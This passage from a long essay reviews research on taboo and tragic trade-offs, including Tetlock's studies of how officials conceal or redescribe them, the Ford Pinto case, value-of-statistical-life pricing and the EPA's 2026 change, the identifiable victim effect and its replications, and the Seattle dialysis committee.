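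Tetlock and colleagues attribute the penalty for slowness to constitutive incommensurability, the idea that merely weighing a life against money degrades it. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the time people take over a decision is evidence of how close the options seem to them. If Robert needed a week to decide that Johnny was worth more than new equipment, he might have let Johnny die if saving him had cost slightly more, so readers could reasonably worry about the next child. Tetlock and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why readers were especially willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after a hesitant Robert had saved the boy.

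Work from another laboratory fits the second explanation. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner argued that sacred values can make a decision easier because people who hold them refuse to consider the trade-off. As they predicted, the difficulty of a decision and the negative emotion attached to it followed different patterns in two experiments at the University of Zurich. If a sacred value normally makes the answer obvious, someone who finds the question hard probably doesn't hold that value.

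Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, draws a wider conclusion from such results. It argues that people are expected to know at once which options to reject, unless every option breaks an equally important norm. They are not supposed to ask anyone else or try other ways to describe the choice, although a good policy analyst's job is roughly to do both.

The experiment can't separate the effects of time and difficulty, because Robert was always either quick and untroubled or slow and troubled. A reader might forgive an administrator who found the answer obvious but spent a month checking the figures.

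Still, a real administrator's incentives are fairly clear. If he intends to save the child, he should appear never to have considered the money. If he intends to spend the money elsewhere, looking decisive helps much less, since it lowered outrage only from 5.71 to 5.14. Persuading people that he faced a tragic trade-off would help more, because outrage was only a little over 3 when Robert took a long time to choose between two boys. He would do best if nobody learned that he had a choice.

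People sometimes find a trade-off easier to make when they don't know what they are trading off. In another of the team's experiments, 330 people played insurance agents who had to price a fire policy for a house in a high-risk zone. To make a fair profit, the company needed to charge about $1,000 for such a house, or $430 if it charged every customer the same. After setting a price, some agents learned that 70 percent of the people in the high-risk zone were Black, compared with 10 percent in the low-risk zone. Of the liberals, 27 of 52 then lowered their price, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals cut it by $190 on average.

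The fire risk was the same as before. Someone can have excellent reasons for refusing to charge a historically mistreated group more, and the liberals mostly gave moral reasons rather than disputing the statistics. But if an insurer never looks up who lives in each zone, neither it nor its customers have to confront the problem.

### The tactics on Fiske and Tetlock's list

In 1997, Fiske and Tetlock listed five ways officials protect themselves from this kind of anger: concealment, obfuscation, buck-passing, procrastination and demagoguery.

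Fiske and Tetlock use "concealment" only for secrecy about a decision or its criteria. They say, for example, that it is not uncommon for organ allocation committees to consider a patient's status and rank, though the committees could never admit it in public. They use "obfuscation" for misdescription. When the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, speaks of maximizing long-term prosperity, it avoids saying that it will sacrifice some jobs now to hold down inflation later. A university that says "diversity is excellence" avoids saying that it sets higher admission standards for some racial groups than for others, to make up for past discrimination. Fiske and Tetlock argue that candour about the trade-off would often be political suicide, and they don't accuse these officials of doing anything immoral.

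They think secrecy rarely lasts in a democracy, because sooner or later some group decides it got less than its share and demands to know who was responsible. Officials then turn to avoiding the decision, either by passing it to someone else or by putting it off.

Congress passed the buck when it set up a commission to decide which military bases to close. Closing a base can devastate one town for a small benefit to the whole country, and few elected representatives want to vote for that. Everyone knew the commission existed, so buck-passing can work in the open, as long as voters blame the commission more than they blame the people who created it.

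Demagoguery is a tactic for parties out of power, which don't have to allocate anything. They can search for the government's taboo trade-offs and accuse ministers of exchanging lives for money or blood for oil. The main restraint on them is their own record in government or the prospect of governing again soon.

Without such restraint, Fiske and Tetlock expect a cycle in which the government hides its trade-offs until the opposition finds one that outrages the public, wins office, and then has to hide trade-offs of its own. This resembles Calabresi and Bobbitt's cycle, but political ambition drives it, and the method of allocation need not change.

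Fiske and Tetlock also tried to predict which trade-offs would need the most hiding. In their theory, people relate to each other through communal sharing, authority, equal exchange or market pricing, and most cultures rank these in roughly that order. Outrage should grow with the number of steps a trade-off takes down the ranking. Paying cash for a kidney takes three steps, from sharing to the market. Swapping an eye for a kidney takes two, which seems wrong but less abhorrent. Letting rank influence who gets a kidney takes only one. By this reasoning, a hospital would have more reason to hide a price than a favour to a senator. When they published the theory, they had pilot data and many examples, and they presented the ranking as a general tendency with exceptions.

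### The drug that nobody wanted to approve

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, studied buck-passing and procrastination. Participants played US Food and Drug Administration regulators deciding whether to permit an anticlotting drug called Carozile. The number of people its side effects would kill varied between 0, 100 and 300, and the number it would save between 300, 600 and 900. No one could tell in advance who would live or die. The experiment also varied whether the drug was already on sale or still banned, and whether participants decided anonymously or knew they would be publicly accountable.

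Participants could postpone the decision for up to a year, but were told there was virtually no chance that anyone would find a drug without the side effects in that time. In some cases they could also refer the decision to an invented body, the Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis.

When the drug, Carozile, was banned and would kill some people, accountable participants were much more inclined to delay or refer the decision, even though it would usually save far more people than it killed. If Carozile saves 900 people and kills 100, approving it leaves 800 more alive, and by assumption there is almost nothing to gain by waiting. If it saves 300 and kills 300, delay is harmless and hesitation seems sensible. Participants tolerated less risk from a banned drug than from one already on sale, although the deaths would be just as real.

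Tetlock and Boettger think that loss aversion and accountable people's desire to avoid blame reinforce each other. People weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, on the estimate that Fiske and Tetlock cite. If an approved drug kills patients, their families will blame the regulator, but patients who die because a drug is still banned may never learn that it could have saved them.

Accountable participants also reasoned about the risky new drug in more complex ways and recognized more of the competing considerations. According to Fiske and Tetlock, complex thinkers were especially uncomfortable with both options and keen to avoid them. So making officials answer to the public could improve their reasoning but also make them less willing to act on it.

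The decision about Carozile is a tragic trade-off, because lives are at stake on both sides, although Fiske and Tetlock present this study as evidence of how officials handle taboo trade-offs. The study shows that people avoid decisions that create victims, whether or not money is involved. Readers of Robert's story respected slow deliberation when lives were at stake on both sides, so a regulator who spends a year on Carozile might look conscientious.

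The invented agency has an advantage over Robert because it exists to compare costs and benefits, so nobody could be shocked when it does. The regulator can adopt its answer without personally weighing anything, and this would work just as well if the adviser were a machine.

### Changing the description

Tetlock's later review of the research found that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, Tetlock and colleagues report that people soften their opposition to organ markets when they become convinced that sales would save people who would otherwise die because of the shortage, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation. The trade-off then looks more like one between lives than one between lives and money.

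Opposition to taboo trade-offs softens only up to a point. *Coping With Trade-Offs*, a 2000 book chapter by Tetlock, describes a survey about markets for organs and for adoption. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Bet On It, 90 percent of respondents opposed these markets at first. Opposition fell to 60 percent when Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers for organs or babies, everyone had a high guaranteed income, and every alternative to a market had failed. About a third of the opponents therefore had objections that a better proposal could meet, while the rest either disliked the sale itself or didn't believe the assurances.

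Changing how a proposal is described is easier than changing the proposal itself. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, studied a real practice of the Catholic Church. Some American parishes had more requests for Masses than their priests could say, so they sent the surplus to priests in India, together with part of the donation. The researchers described this practice to 101 undergraduates. One group also read that everyone belongs to God's community and that it doesn't matter to God who says the Mass. A second group read that the Church was matching supply to demand in the market for prayer, and a third read no justification.

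Distress averaged 4.00 out of 7 with no justification, 3.78 with the market justification and 2.81 with the religious one, which was three sentences about God's community. The priests, prayers and payment were the same in all three cases.

To test whether the students' distress was real or they were just giving respectable answers, the researchers had them rate household products, on the theory that people who feel morally unclean will want cleaning products. Students who had not read the religious justification did prefer cleaning products slightly more than those who had, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Brian Earp and colleagues (2014) later repeated the soap experiment on which this measure was based and could not reproduce its effect, so the ratings are weak evidence that the distress was sincere.

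Another experiment, with 193 undergraduates, tested whether distraction makes people more susceptible to a justification. Students read about the outsourced prayers while remembering an eight-digit number. The religious justification produced less distress than the market one, by 0.61 points when the number was easy, such as one digit repeated eight times, and by 1.50 points when it was hard. This suggests that distracted people take a description at face value, which would be useful to any institution whose public is not paying close attention. However, the paper reports the difference between the two gaps as significant at the .001 level, while its test statistic corresponds to a probability of about .04, so the experiment needs to be repeated with a larger sample before anyone relies on the effect.

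Studies of medicine pricing found similar results, some of them among people who were not students. In a survey of 1,975 adults, 86 percent thought medicine should be priced according to need, and 56 percent thought the same of software. Another 863 adults read about a drug company that either set prices by what customers would pay or offered low prices to patients who needed them. The first policy bothered people far more (4.97 versus 2.65) and made them more likely to say they would complain about the company or ask their doctor for a generic drug instead.

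The way a drug company justifies a high price can affect how people react to it. After Abbott Laboratories raised the price of one of its drugs by 400 percent, some doctors called for a boycott. McGraw and colleagues report that the company warded off such threats by explaining that it needed the money for research into new drugs. This presented the price as something that would help future patients. Genentech met with anger over the $100,000 price of its cancer drug Avastin after an executive said that the price reflected the value of innovation and new therapies.

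Redescription works less well on a suspicious audience. In the last of these experiments, some participants were first prompted to think about how companies try to persuade people. For them, a justification based on shared welfare lost its advantage over one based on profit.

Political loyalty can have the same effect. President Clinton let large campaign donors stay overnight in the White House, and in an earlier study McGraw and Tetlock gave people a kinder explanation, that friends were returning favours to friends. Johar points out in *The Price of Friendship* (2005) that this explanation did not reduce the anger of people who already hated Clinton, and that the study can't show whether they disbelieved it, rejected it as an excuse or never took it in.

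Tetlock's chapter also describes a test of whether politicians can simply explain a trade-off instead of redescribing it. The results, again as Bet On It summarizes them, were discouraging. Students who favoured abortion rights, opposed them or felt ambivalent read statements by politicians on each side. Some politicians denied that any trade-off existed, some admitted one and said they were unsure of the answer, and some explained at length why both sides had a legitimate claim before choosing one.

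The more complex a politician's explanation, the less his own side trusted and respected him, which Tetlock calls the "traitor" effect. The other side gave him hardly any credit for acknowledging its view, and only the deeply ambivalent students preferred him. In the case of the two sick boys, by contrast, readers liked to see an administrator agonize, but they had no prior loyalty to either boy. On abortion, many people think only one side's value is sacred, so a politician who agonizes looks to them like Robert weighing Johnny's life against a million dollars.

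Fiske and Tetlock propose a more honest procedure called pluralizing. Each member of a committee would have to devise and defend a solution based on each of the four kinds of relationship. For organs, these might be an appeal for gifts, a law that requires donation, a rule that only willing donors can receive organs, and a market. Members would learn why reasonable people start from different premises, and they could combine the solutions, perhaps with a medical threshold followed by a lottery. The procedure might well produce better policy, but members would eventually have to explain a complex compromise to their own supporters, and the traitor effect would turn those supporters against them.

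### Companies that put a price on safety

Jurors can express their outrage by awarding damages. The best-known case concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* publicized an internal Ford analysis of fires caused by leaking fuel. The analysis valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, added sums for burns and destroyed vehicles, and estimated that preventing the fires would be worth $49.5 million. Modifying 12.5 million cars and light trucks at $11 each would have cost $137 million, far more than the estimated benefit.

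The following year, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned in a Pinto at thirteen. The judge later cut the award to $3.5 million.

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed that Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator. It concerned fires when vehicles of all makes rolled over, not Pintos hit from behind. The figure of $200,000 per death came from the regulator. The memo was therefore not quite what it became famous as, Ford's decision to let its customers burn. The Grimshaw jury never saw it, but did see evidence that Ford had passed up inexpensive ways to make the Pinto safer.

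Ford could have built a safer car, so this doesn't clear the company. But the public remembers the calculation far better than the fuel tank's design, much as readers held Robert's deliberation against him even when Johnny lived.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors respond when a company weighs safety costs against lives. Several hundred people eligible for jury service read about a car company whose vehicles had a defect that caused fatal burns. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save and had decided against the repair. Participants tended to punish a company more heavily if it had done this analysis.

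Companies that placed a higher value on each life also tended to face larger awards. This is perverse if the aim is safety, because a company that values a life at $4 million will pay for many repairs that a company using $1 million would reject. Viscusi argues that jurors treat the company's figure as a starting point and feel that the penalty must exceed it to teach the company a lesson.

Jurors may have had a better reason for some of their anger. A company that calculates how many people a defect will kill and sells the car anyway has acted knowingly, and the law generally treats knowing harm as worse than carelessness. But every carmaker leaves out some safety features, because a car with all of them would be unaffordable. If the law punishes companies that write down how they weighed cost against safety, it encourages others to weigh them by instinct or discuss them only by telephone.

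### What stories and students can show about institutions

Nearly all this evidence comes from people responding to stories a few paragraphs long. Johar, commenting on earlier work by McGraw and Tetlock, thinks such stories can distort the results in two ways. They mention one norm and little else, so participants may report how one ought to react rather than how they would. They also leave little room for asking why somebody acted as they did, which people do constantly in real life. She suggests checking stated principles against the auction site eBay, where people regularly sell objects of sentimental value that many participants said nobody should sell at any price.

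Readers of Robert's story learn exactly what he was choosing between and how hard he found the choice, which the public almost never learns about real decisions. Actual patients see a letter from the hospital, and they might suspect a budget behind it or blame the disease. The experiment therefore measures how people would react if they could see the weighing, which concealment is meant to prevent.

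Students are also unusual judges, particularly members of the Spartacist Youth League. But the adults in the drug-pricing studies reacted in much the same direction, which suggests that age and education don't fully explain the results. People also seem to avoid taboo trade-offs even when doing so costs them money. McGraw, Davis and colleagues, in *The price of not putting a price on love*, found that people choosing things for weddings and funerals preferred more expensive items to equally appealing cheaper ones, searched less for low prices and were less willing to negotiate. Experienced buyers showed the same preference for expensive items, so inexperience alone doesn't explain it.

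Students are weaker substitutes for officials. The students who delayed Carozile had no career at risk, but they also lacked training, colleagues and a statute telling them what to do. A professional regulator might be hardened to such choices, or might be far more cautious after seeing what happened to a predecessor. The experiment shows that pressure to avoid blame can change decisions even when people have almost nothing to lose, but it can't measure how often agencies give in to that pressure.

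Nor can it show that hiding a trade-off pays. Suppose that an open decision would provoke outrage *o*, that a hidden one has a probability *q* of coming out, and that people who discover it feel additional anger *c* at the deception. Hiding the decision then lowers the expected outrage only if

*q* × (*o* + *c*) < *o*.

If the deception doubles the anger, officials gain from secrecy as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. The experiments on Robert give a reasonable idea of *o*. They don't measure *q*, which depends on journalists, courts and disgruntled employees, or *c*, because Robert wasn't caught hiding what he had done in any version of the story.

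## Studies of identified and statistical lives

A hidden trade-off is more likely to come out if the people who lose by it can tell that they have lost. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between identified and statistical lives in his essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes its best-known passage. In it, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers swamp the post office with coins to save her. But when people hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and cause a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths, hardly any of them shed a tear or reach for a chequebook.

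The girl is an identified life, a known person in danger. The patients of Massachusetts are statistical lives, meaning expected deaths among many people who each face a small risk. Schelling sharpened the contrast by giving the girl only a few more months, while the hospitals might save many people for decades. But the two cases also differ in other ways. The girl's supporters choose to give a few coins, while the sales tax would be compulsory, and people may doubt that the state would spend it on hospitals.

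### How a statistical life gets a price

Schelling's essay helped to start the modern way of pricing statistical lives, which is to ask what people would pay to lower their own risk. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some pollutant this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life:

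value = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000.

The people in the group have priced a very small risk, as people do when they take a dangerous job for higher wages. They have not priced their own lives, and presumably none of them would agree to die for $10 million. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) explain in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that economists infer these payments from such behaviour, including purchases of safer cars and bicycle helmets, or from structured surveys. The economist Trudy Cameron has suggested dropping the phrase "value of a statistical life" and talking about people's willingness to swap money for "microrisks", which is less offensive and more accurate.

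The ratio changes as the risk grows. Jenni and Loewenstein cite evidence that people would pay more than ten times as much to avoid a 10 percent chance of death as to avoid a 1 percent chance. A figure derived from tiny risks therefore can't be used to decide how much to spend on someone who will certainly die without help.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department has kept the same method and adjusted for prices and real incomes, so the official value of preventing a road death has risen partly because Americans have become richer.

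Governments sometimes spend less than these values to prevent a death. In a column that Econlib quotes, the economist Robert Frank gives a version of Schelling's puzzle in which a community spends millions to save a trapped miner but refuses to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save about one life a year. At the department's current figure, the guardrail would be worth building even if it cost 71 times as much and lasted only a year.

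The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to put a dollar value on the deaths its air rules would prevent. When it tightened the standard for fine particles, or soot, in 2024, it said the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and could bring $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. In January 2026 it stopped putting a dollar value on deaths prevented by reducing soot and ozone, beginning with a rule on combustion turbines. Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) that the agency had "quietly debuted" the change in a preliminary version of the rule on its website.

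The agency's main reason was uncertainty. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, quotes the agency as saying that its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". The agency said it would keep estimating emissions but would not put a value on the health effects until it trusted its models enough to do so. It also questioned whether to count benefits from making air cleaner than the national standard requires, or from reducing soot under a rule aimed at another pollutant.

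Hubbell and Krupnick reject all of this, pointing out that the agency published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades and that its scientific reviewers repeatedly supported its methods. Hubbell is defending his own work, since he once led the team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits. But anyone can check his and Krupnick's other point, that the cost of a regulation is uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis still gives it in dollars, with six lines on the uncertainty. If uncertainty were reason enough to leave out the benefits, it would also be reason enough to leave out the costs. Harvard's Salata Institute, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, adds that even a wide range, such as $500 million to $1 billion, is more useful than no figure.

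An agency spokesperson replied, in a statement printed by The Republic, that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact". This is logically true, and in many cases the law doesn't let the agency base its decision on monetary estimates anyway. Hubbell and Krupnick say the estimates matter as part of the agency's public justification for a rule, so dropping them changes what the public sees even if nothing else changes.

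### Four explanations for Baby Jessica

In 1987 an eighteen-month-old girl named Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas. Donors sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to spend far more on identified people than on statistical ones. As far as they knew, they were the first to study it systematically. They began by distinguishing four ways in which Jessica differs from a statistical child.

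People knew a great deal about the girl, so her case was vivid. She would certainly die without help, whereas nobody can be sure how many deaths a safety rule will prevent. The accident had already happened, which makes it easier to think about blame. She was also the only person in danger, so rescuers could save everyone at risk.

In their first study, 127 people judged pairs of scenarios that differed in one of these ways. Two of the differences mattered. Among the 86 people who rated the scenarios separately, 26 gave more weight to preventing ten certain deaths than ten expected ones, and 6 gave less. Among people who compared the two scenarios directly, the gap shrank to 11 against 8. The share of the group that could be saved had a more consistent effect. Of the same 86 people, 44 thought it more important to save all 25 people who die at one highway interchange than 25 of the 50,000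 who die on American roads, while 13 thought the opposite. People who compared the two programmes side by side showed the same preference, by 21 to 3, so they apparently endorsed it on reflection. Describing the victim as a young secretary on her way to visit her parents made no difference. People who rated the scenarios separately even gave slightly more weight to preventing a poisoning than to treating one.

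In a second study, at Pittsburgh airport, certainty made no significant difference, and the result for the share saved was weaker. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be due entirely to the proportion of people saved. They acknowledged that a programme saving 25 out of 25 people may simply sound more effective.

The airport study also included a more direct test, in which travellers imagined running a hospital with a tight budget. Some imagined they had refused a costly experimental treatment that had a 0.1 percent chance of saving a child with lead poisoning. Others imagined they had refused to pay for lead tests for all local children, when there was a 0.1 percent chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal dose. In both versions a child then died, but only in the first had that child already been a patient at the time of the refusal. Travellers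 who had refused the treatment felt more responsible for the death than those who had refused the tests, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that proportions fully explained why people give more to identified victims. Any detail about a victim, even a name, might itself attract sympathy, so they tried to identify victims without revealing anything about them. They gave 76 students $10 each and then took it away from half of them by drawing lots. Those who kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs. Some drew that person's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. Nobody learned who the person was. Students gave an average of $3.42 when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not.

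A second experiment involved a charity that builds houses for poor families. A letter described several families and said either that the charity had already chosen which one would get the house or that it would choose later. It didn't say which family had been chosen. People gave an average of $2.93 out of $5 in the first case and $2.33 in the second. The family's need was the same either way, so this tested the effect of identification alone. But the evidence from the two experiments is not very strong, because the difference in the second only just reached statistical significance and the students in the first were assigned to conditions by whole session rather than individually.

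In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people $5 to complete a survey and invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 after seeing Rokia's picture and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

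Small and colleagues then tried to make people more consistent by telling some participants about the research and about Baby Jessica before asking for money. Donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations to the statistical victims barely changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, people gave Rokia $2.38 when they read only about her and $1.43 when they read the statistics as well. Thinking harder seemed to make people treat the two kinds of victim alike by giving less to Rokia.

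### What the replications left standing

Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. FORRT's online record of replications lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia study from *Sympathy and callousness*. It marks that attempt, by Maier and colleagues (2024), as failed. Identification explained about 6 percent of the variation in donations in the first Rokia experiment and essentially none in the replication, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent.

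The evidence in the wider literature looks only slightly stronger. A meta-analysis of 41 results put the average correlation between identifying a victim and giving help at .05. It found the effect mainly when the victim was a single person, or when the appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for needing help. The three studies with the most statistical power, including one with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings. They estimated the correlation at .002.

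These correlations are easier to judge in dollars. In the first Rokia experiment, the identified victim received $1.66 more than statistical victims did, and donations typically differed from the average by about $2. With that much variation, a correlation of .05 means that an identified victim receives roughly 20 cents more than a statistical one, and a correlation of .002 means less than a cent more.

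Another well-known experiment, by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, found that a name and a picture increased giving for one sick child but not for a group of eight. A replication with 1,835 Americans found no such pattern. It may have missed a small effect, because participants were dividing an imaginary $5, and they offered about $3 on average, with many offering all of it. But they offered less when the sick children were Russian, so the measure could detect some differences.

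Identifying a victim seems to affect people's feelings more reliably than their donations. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture or a story made people more emotional about a child but no more willing to donate. In one experiment, the personal version lowered donations. Other researchers have found that a story about one person can win less support for a public policy than statistics do. This makes it harder to explain government budgets by the way people give to charity.

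Little of the effect survives as a general claim about generosity. A sympathetic photograph of one poor child may bring in slightly more money. The finding that people give more once the recipient has been chosen could still be right, since the replications of Rokia and of Kogut and Ritov didn't test it, but it rests on only two modest experiments. The effect's reputation is still stronger than the evidence for it. *Narrative over Numbers* (2026), which tests for the effect in 16 language models, introduces it as "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology".

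Real cases like Baby Jessica's must look so convincing partly because people remember the victims who attracted money. Donors once gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog stranded on a ship in the Pacific, but most sick children, who also have names and faces, never appear on television. A fair comparison would include those children too.

It isn't clear that governments used to spend more on identified patients than on statistical lives. Estimates from around 1980 put the cost of saving a year of life at about $10,000 for kidney transplants, $40,000 for highway rescue cars and $50,000 for home dialysis. The American government then valued a statistical life at between $300,000 and $1 million. For someone with thirty years left, that is between $10,000 and $33,000 per year of life, which is close to what the treatments cost.

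### The rule of rescue

In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen used the term "rule of rescue" for the feeling that we must save an identifiable person from imminent death, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. The rule describes what people feel obliged to do. It could be correct as a moral principle even if strangers gave no more to Rokia than to victims described only by statistics, because people can have a duty to help someone without feeling moved to do so.

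Philosophers and economists disagree about whether there is such a duty. Jenni and Loewenstein quote the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who wrote that rescues of identified people can "defy economic or even risk-minimizing sense". But Allan Gibbard thought it immoral to stand by when we can save identifiable lives, and Calabresi and Bobbitt praised the preference for such lives as humanizing.

According to Frank, Schelling denied that the community with the trapped miner was irrational. On his account, the community values the rescue and the guardrail differently because abandoning a known person in distress is not like running a small risk on the road. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the community is right to value them so differently, and a driver who dies for lack of a guardrail loses as much as the miner would have.

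Whether the preference is defensible depends largely on its cause. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that if people care more about Baby Jessica because they saw her parents crying on television, a policy of favouring her would let news editors allocate aid. If the cause is the proportion of a group that is saved, the preference is not much easier to defend, because the choice of group is often arbitrary. For example, a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of everybody.

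A better argument for the duty appeals to fairness. The miner will lose everything if nobody digs, while each driver who goes without a guardrail loses very little safety. If a community has to justify its decision to each person separately, the miner has by far the strongest complaint. Many people find this persuasive, and it explains why certainty should matter as well as numbers. But the argument favours people who face concentrated risk, which is not quite the same as favouring people who can be identified. Suppose a vaccine will kill ten people who have a sensitivity that no test can detect. The risk is fully concentrated on those ten, yet nobody can name them. It seems strange that their claim should become stronger once somebody invents a test.

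One can also reply from the miner's own point of view that, before anyone knows who will be trapped, everyone in the community has reason to prefer the policy that leaves them safest overall. If a rescue costs $2 million and guardrails cost $200,000 for each life saved in a year, the same money spent on guardrails would save ten lives in a year. People might still want some assurance that others would come for them, and might reasonably pay extra for it. That would justify some preference for rescue, though probably not an unlimited one.

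Shepley Orr and Jonathan Wolff (2015) suggest that institutions use cost-effectiveness to decide which drugs and machines to buy, and that doctors then do everything they can with those resources for the patient in front of them. This division of labour matches how medicine often works, and it spares doctors from deciding at the bedside whether a patient's treatment is worth the money. It also resembles the earlier example of the health ministry and the dialysis ward, where neither side had to face the whole shortage. The arrangement is honest only if the institution says what it declined to buy and how many people will die as a result.

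Small and colleagues call the preference inconsistent, but they avoid saying that people give too much to identified victims, since there is no correct amount to give. They also say the preference may do some good, because donors who stopped responding to individual children might keep their money. The experiment with Rokia suggested this, but after the failed replication it would be an unwise basis for a fundraising strategy.

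### Why statistical victims don't complain

A trade-off is easier to conceal when its victims are statistical, even if people feel exactly as much sympathy for them as for identified victims. Johnny's parents know that a particular decision threatens their son, so they can telephone a newspaper, hire a lawyer or protest outside the hospital. When a decision kills people by slightly raising their risk of death, no one close to them knows that it was the cause.

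Imagine a city of a million people in which 5,000 die each year of heart and lung disease, and suppose that a weaker limit on soot would add 50 deaths. Before the decision, each resident faces an extra risk of 1 in 20,000, which is hardly worth an afternoon at a public hearing. Afterwards there are 5,050 deaths. The probability that soot from the weaker limit caused any particular one of them is

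50 ÷ 5,050, or about 1 percent.

Every family can truthfully be told that the new, weaker limit very probably did not cause their relative's death. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not would reject all 5,050 claims, even though the limit caused 50 of the deaths. Families could win only if the limit had more than doubled the number of deaths. No investigator could identify the 50, because a death from soot looks like any other death from heart disease.

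Some statistical victims are identified after the harm occurs. Nobody knows in advance who will hit a tree because a road lacks a guardrail, but after the crash the victim has a name and there may be a lawsuit. Buyers of the Ford Pinto were statistical victims when Ford designed the fuel tank, but Richard Grimshaw was an identified victim by the time a jury heard his case and could be angry on his behalf. Decision-makers are fully protected from complaint only when nobody can name the victims, either before the decision or after it. This is often true of deaths caused by air pollution, slightly understaffed hospitals and cancelled screening programmes.

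The difficulty of tracing soot deaths isn't yet concealment, because no one chose to make them hard to trace. A regulator hides nothing if it announces that it expects 50 extra deaths and accepts them because cleaner air would cost too much, even though no bereaved family will be able to prove that soot killed their relative. A regulator that never looked into the health effects hasn't hidden anything either.

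People can reject an openly stated trade-off even when its victims are only statistical. Calabresi's students refused the evil deity's bargain although no victims had been identified when the deity made the offer. They knew the total number of deaths and were being asked to agree to it.

Statistical deaths are easier to hide than the death of an identified person. To keep quiet about Johnny, a hospital has to deal with his parents, his doctors and any journalist they talk to, while an agency can hide 50 soot deaths by leaving out one number, because that number is the only sign that they happened. The chance of exposure *q* in the earlier inequality is low from the start, so the agency benefits from secrecy even if the public would be furious to discover it.

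This is why it matters that the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of soot and ozone. The agency published the change with its reasons, and outsiders can still use its free software to estimate the deaths. But someone who reads only the turbine analysis will see the companies' costs in dollars and the pollution as a quantity of emissions, with no estimate of deaths to weigh against the costs. The agency's unequal treatment of uncertainty is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that officials meant to hide anything.

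Officials who have to save money can also choose whether the victims are statistical or identified. Cutting prevention or the overall budget is a first-order decision and harms mostly statistical victims, while refusing to treat someone already on the ward harms an identified patient. Cutting prevention therefore draws less attention, even where prevention would save more lives. Oregon did the reverse when it moved money from transplants to care for pregnant women, and the death of one seven-year-old boy made the policy national news.

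## Hidden rationing in medicine: case histories and surveys of doctors

Oregon's legislators at least made their decision in public, but health systems more often limit expensive care without saying so. The sociologist David Mechanic gives the usual names for the ways of rationing care in *Professional Judgment and the Rationing of Medical Care*. Explicit rationing sets administrative limits, such as a list of services an insurer will cover. Implicit rationing gives doctors a fixed budget and lets them decide who goes without. Mechanic treats the charges patients pay themselves as a third method, rationing by price. Seattle used a mixture of these methods in the early 1960s, when a few people had to decide who would get the first long-term dialysis.

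### The Seattle committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a Teflon tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so doctors could connect the patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly. This turned permanent kidney failure from a fatal illness into a treatable one, as Sanford (2009) explains in *What Scribner Wrought*. But treatment cost about $15,000 a year, and there were hardly any machines. When Seattle's dialysis centre opened in 1962, 60 patients needed its 12 places, according to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*.

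The doctors did not want to be alone in choosing among the patients, so they asked the county medical society to appoint a committee of a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The members kept their names secret and knew the patients only by number. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962), who wrote about them for *Life* magazine, found that they understood their role well. The banker said it was to "take the pressure off the doctors", and one of the doctors who had briefed them admitted, "We really dumped it on them." The surgeon slept better after a committee case than after a decision about a patient of his own.

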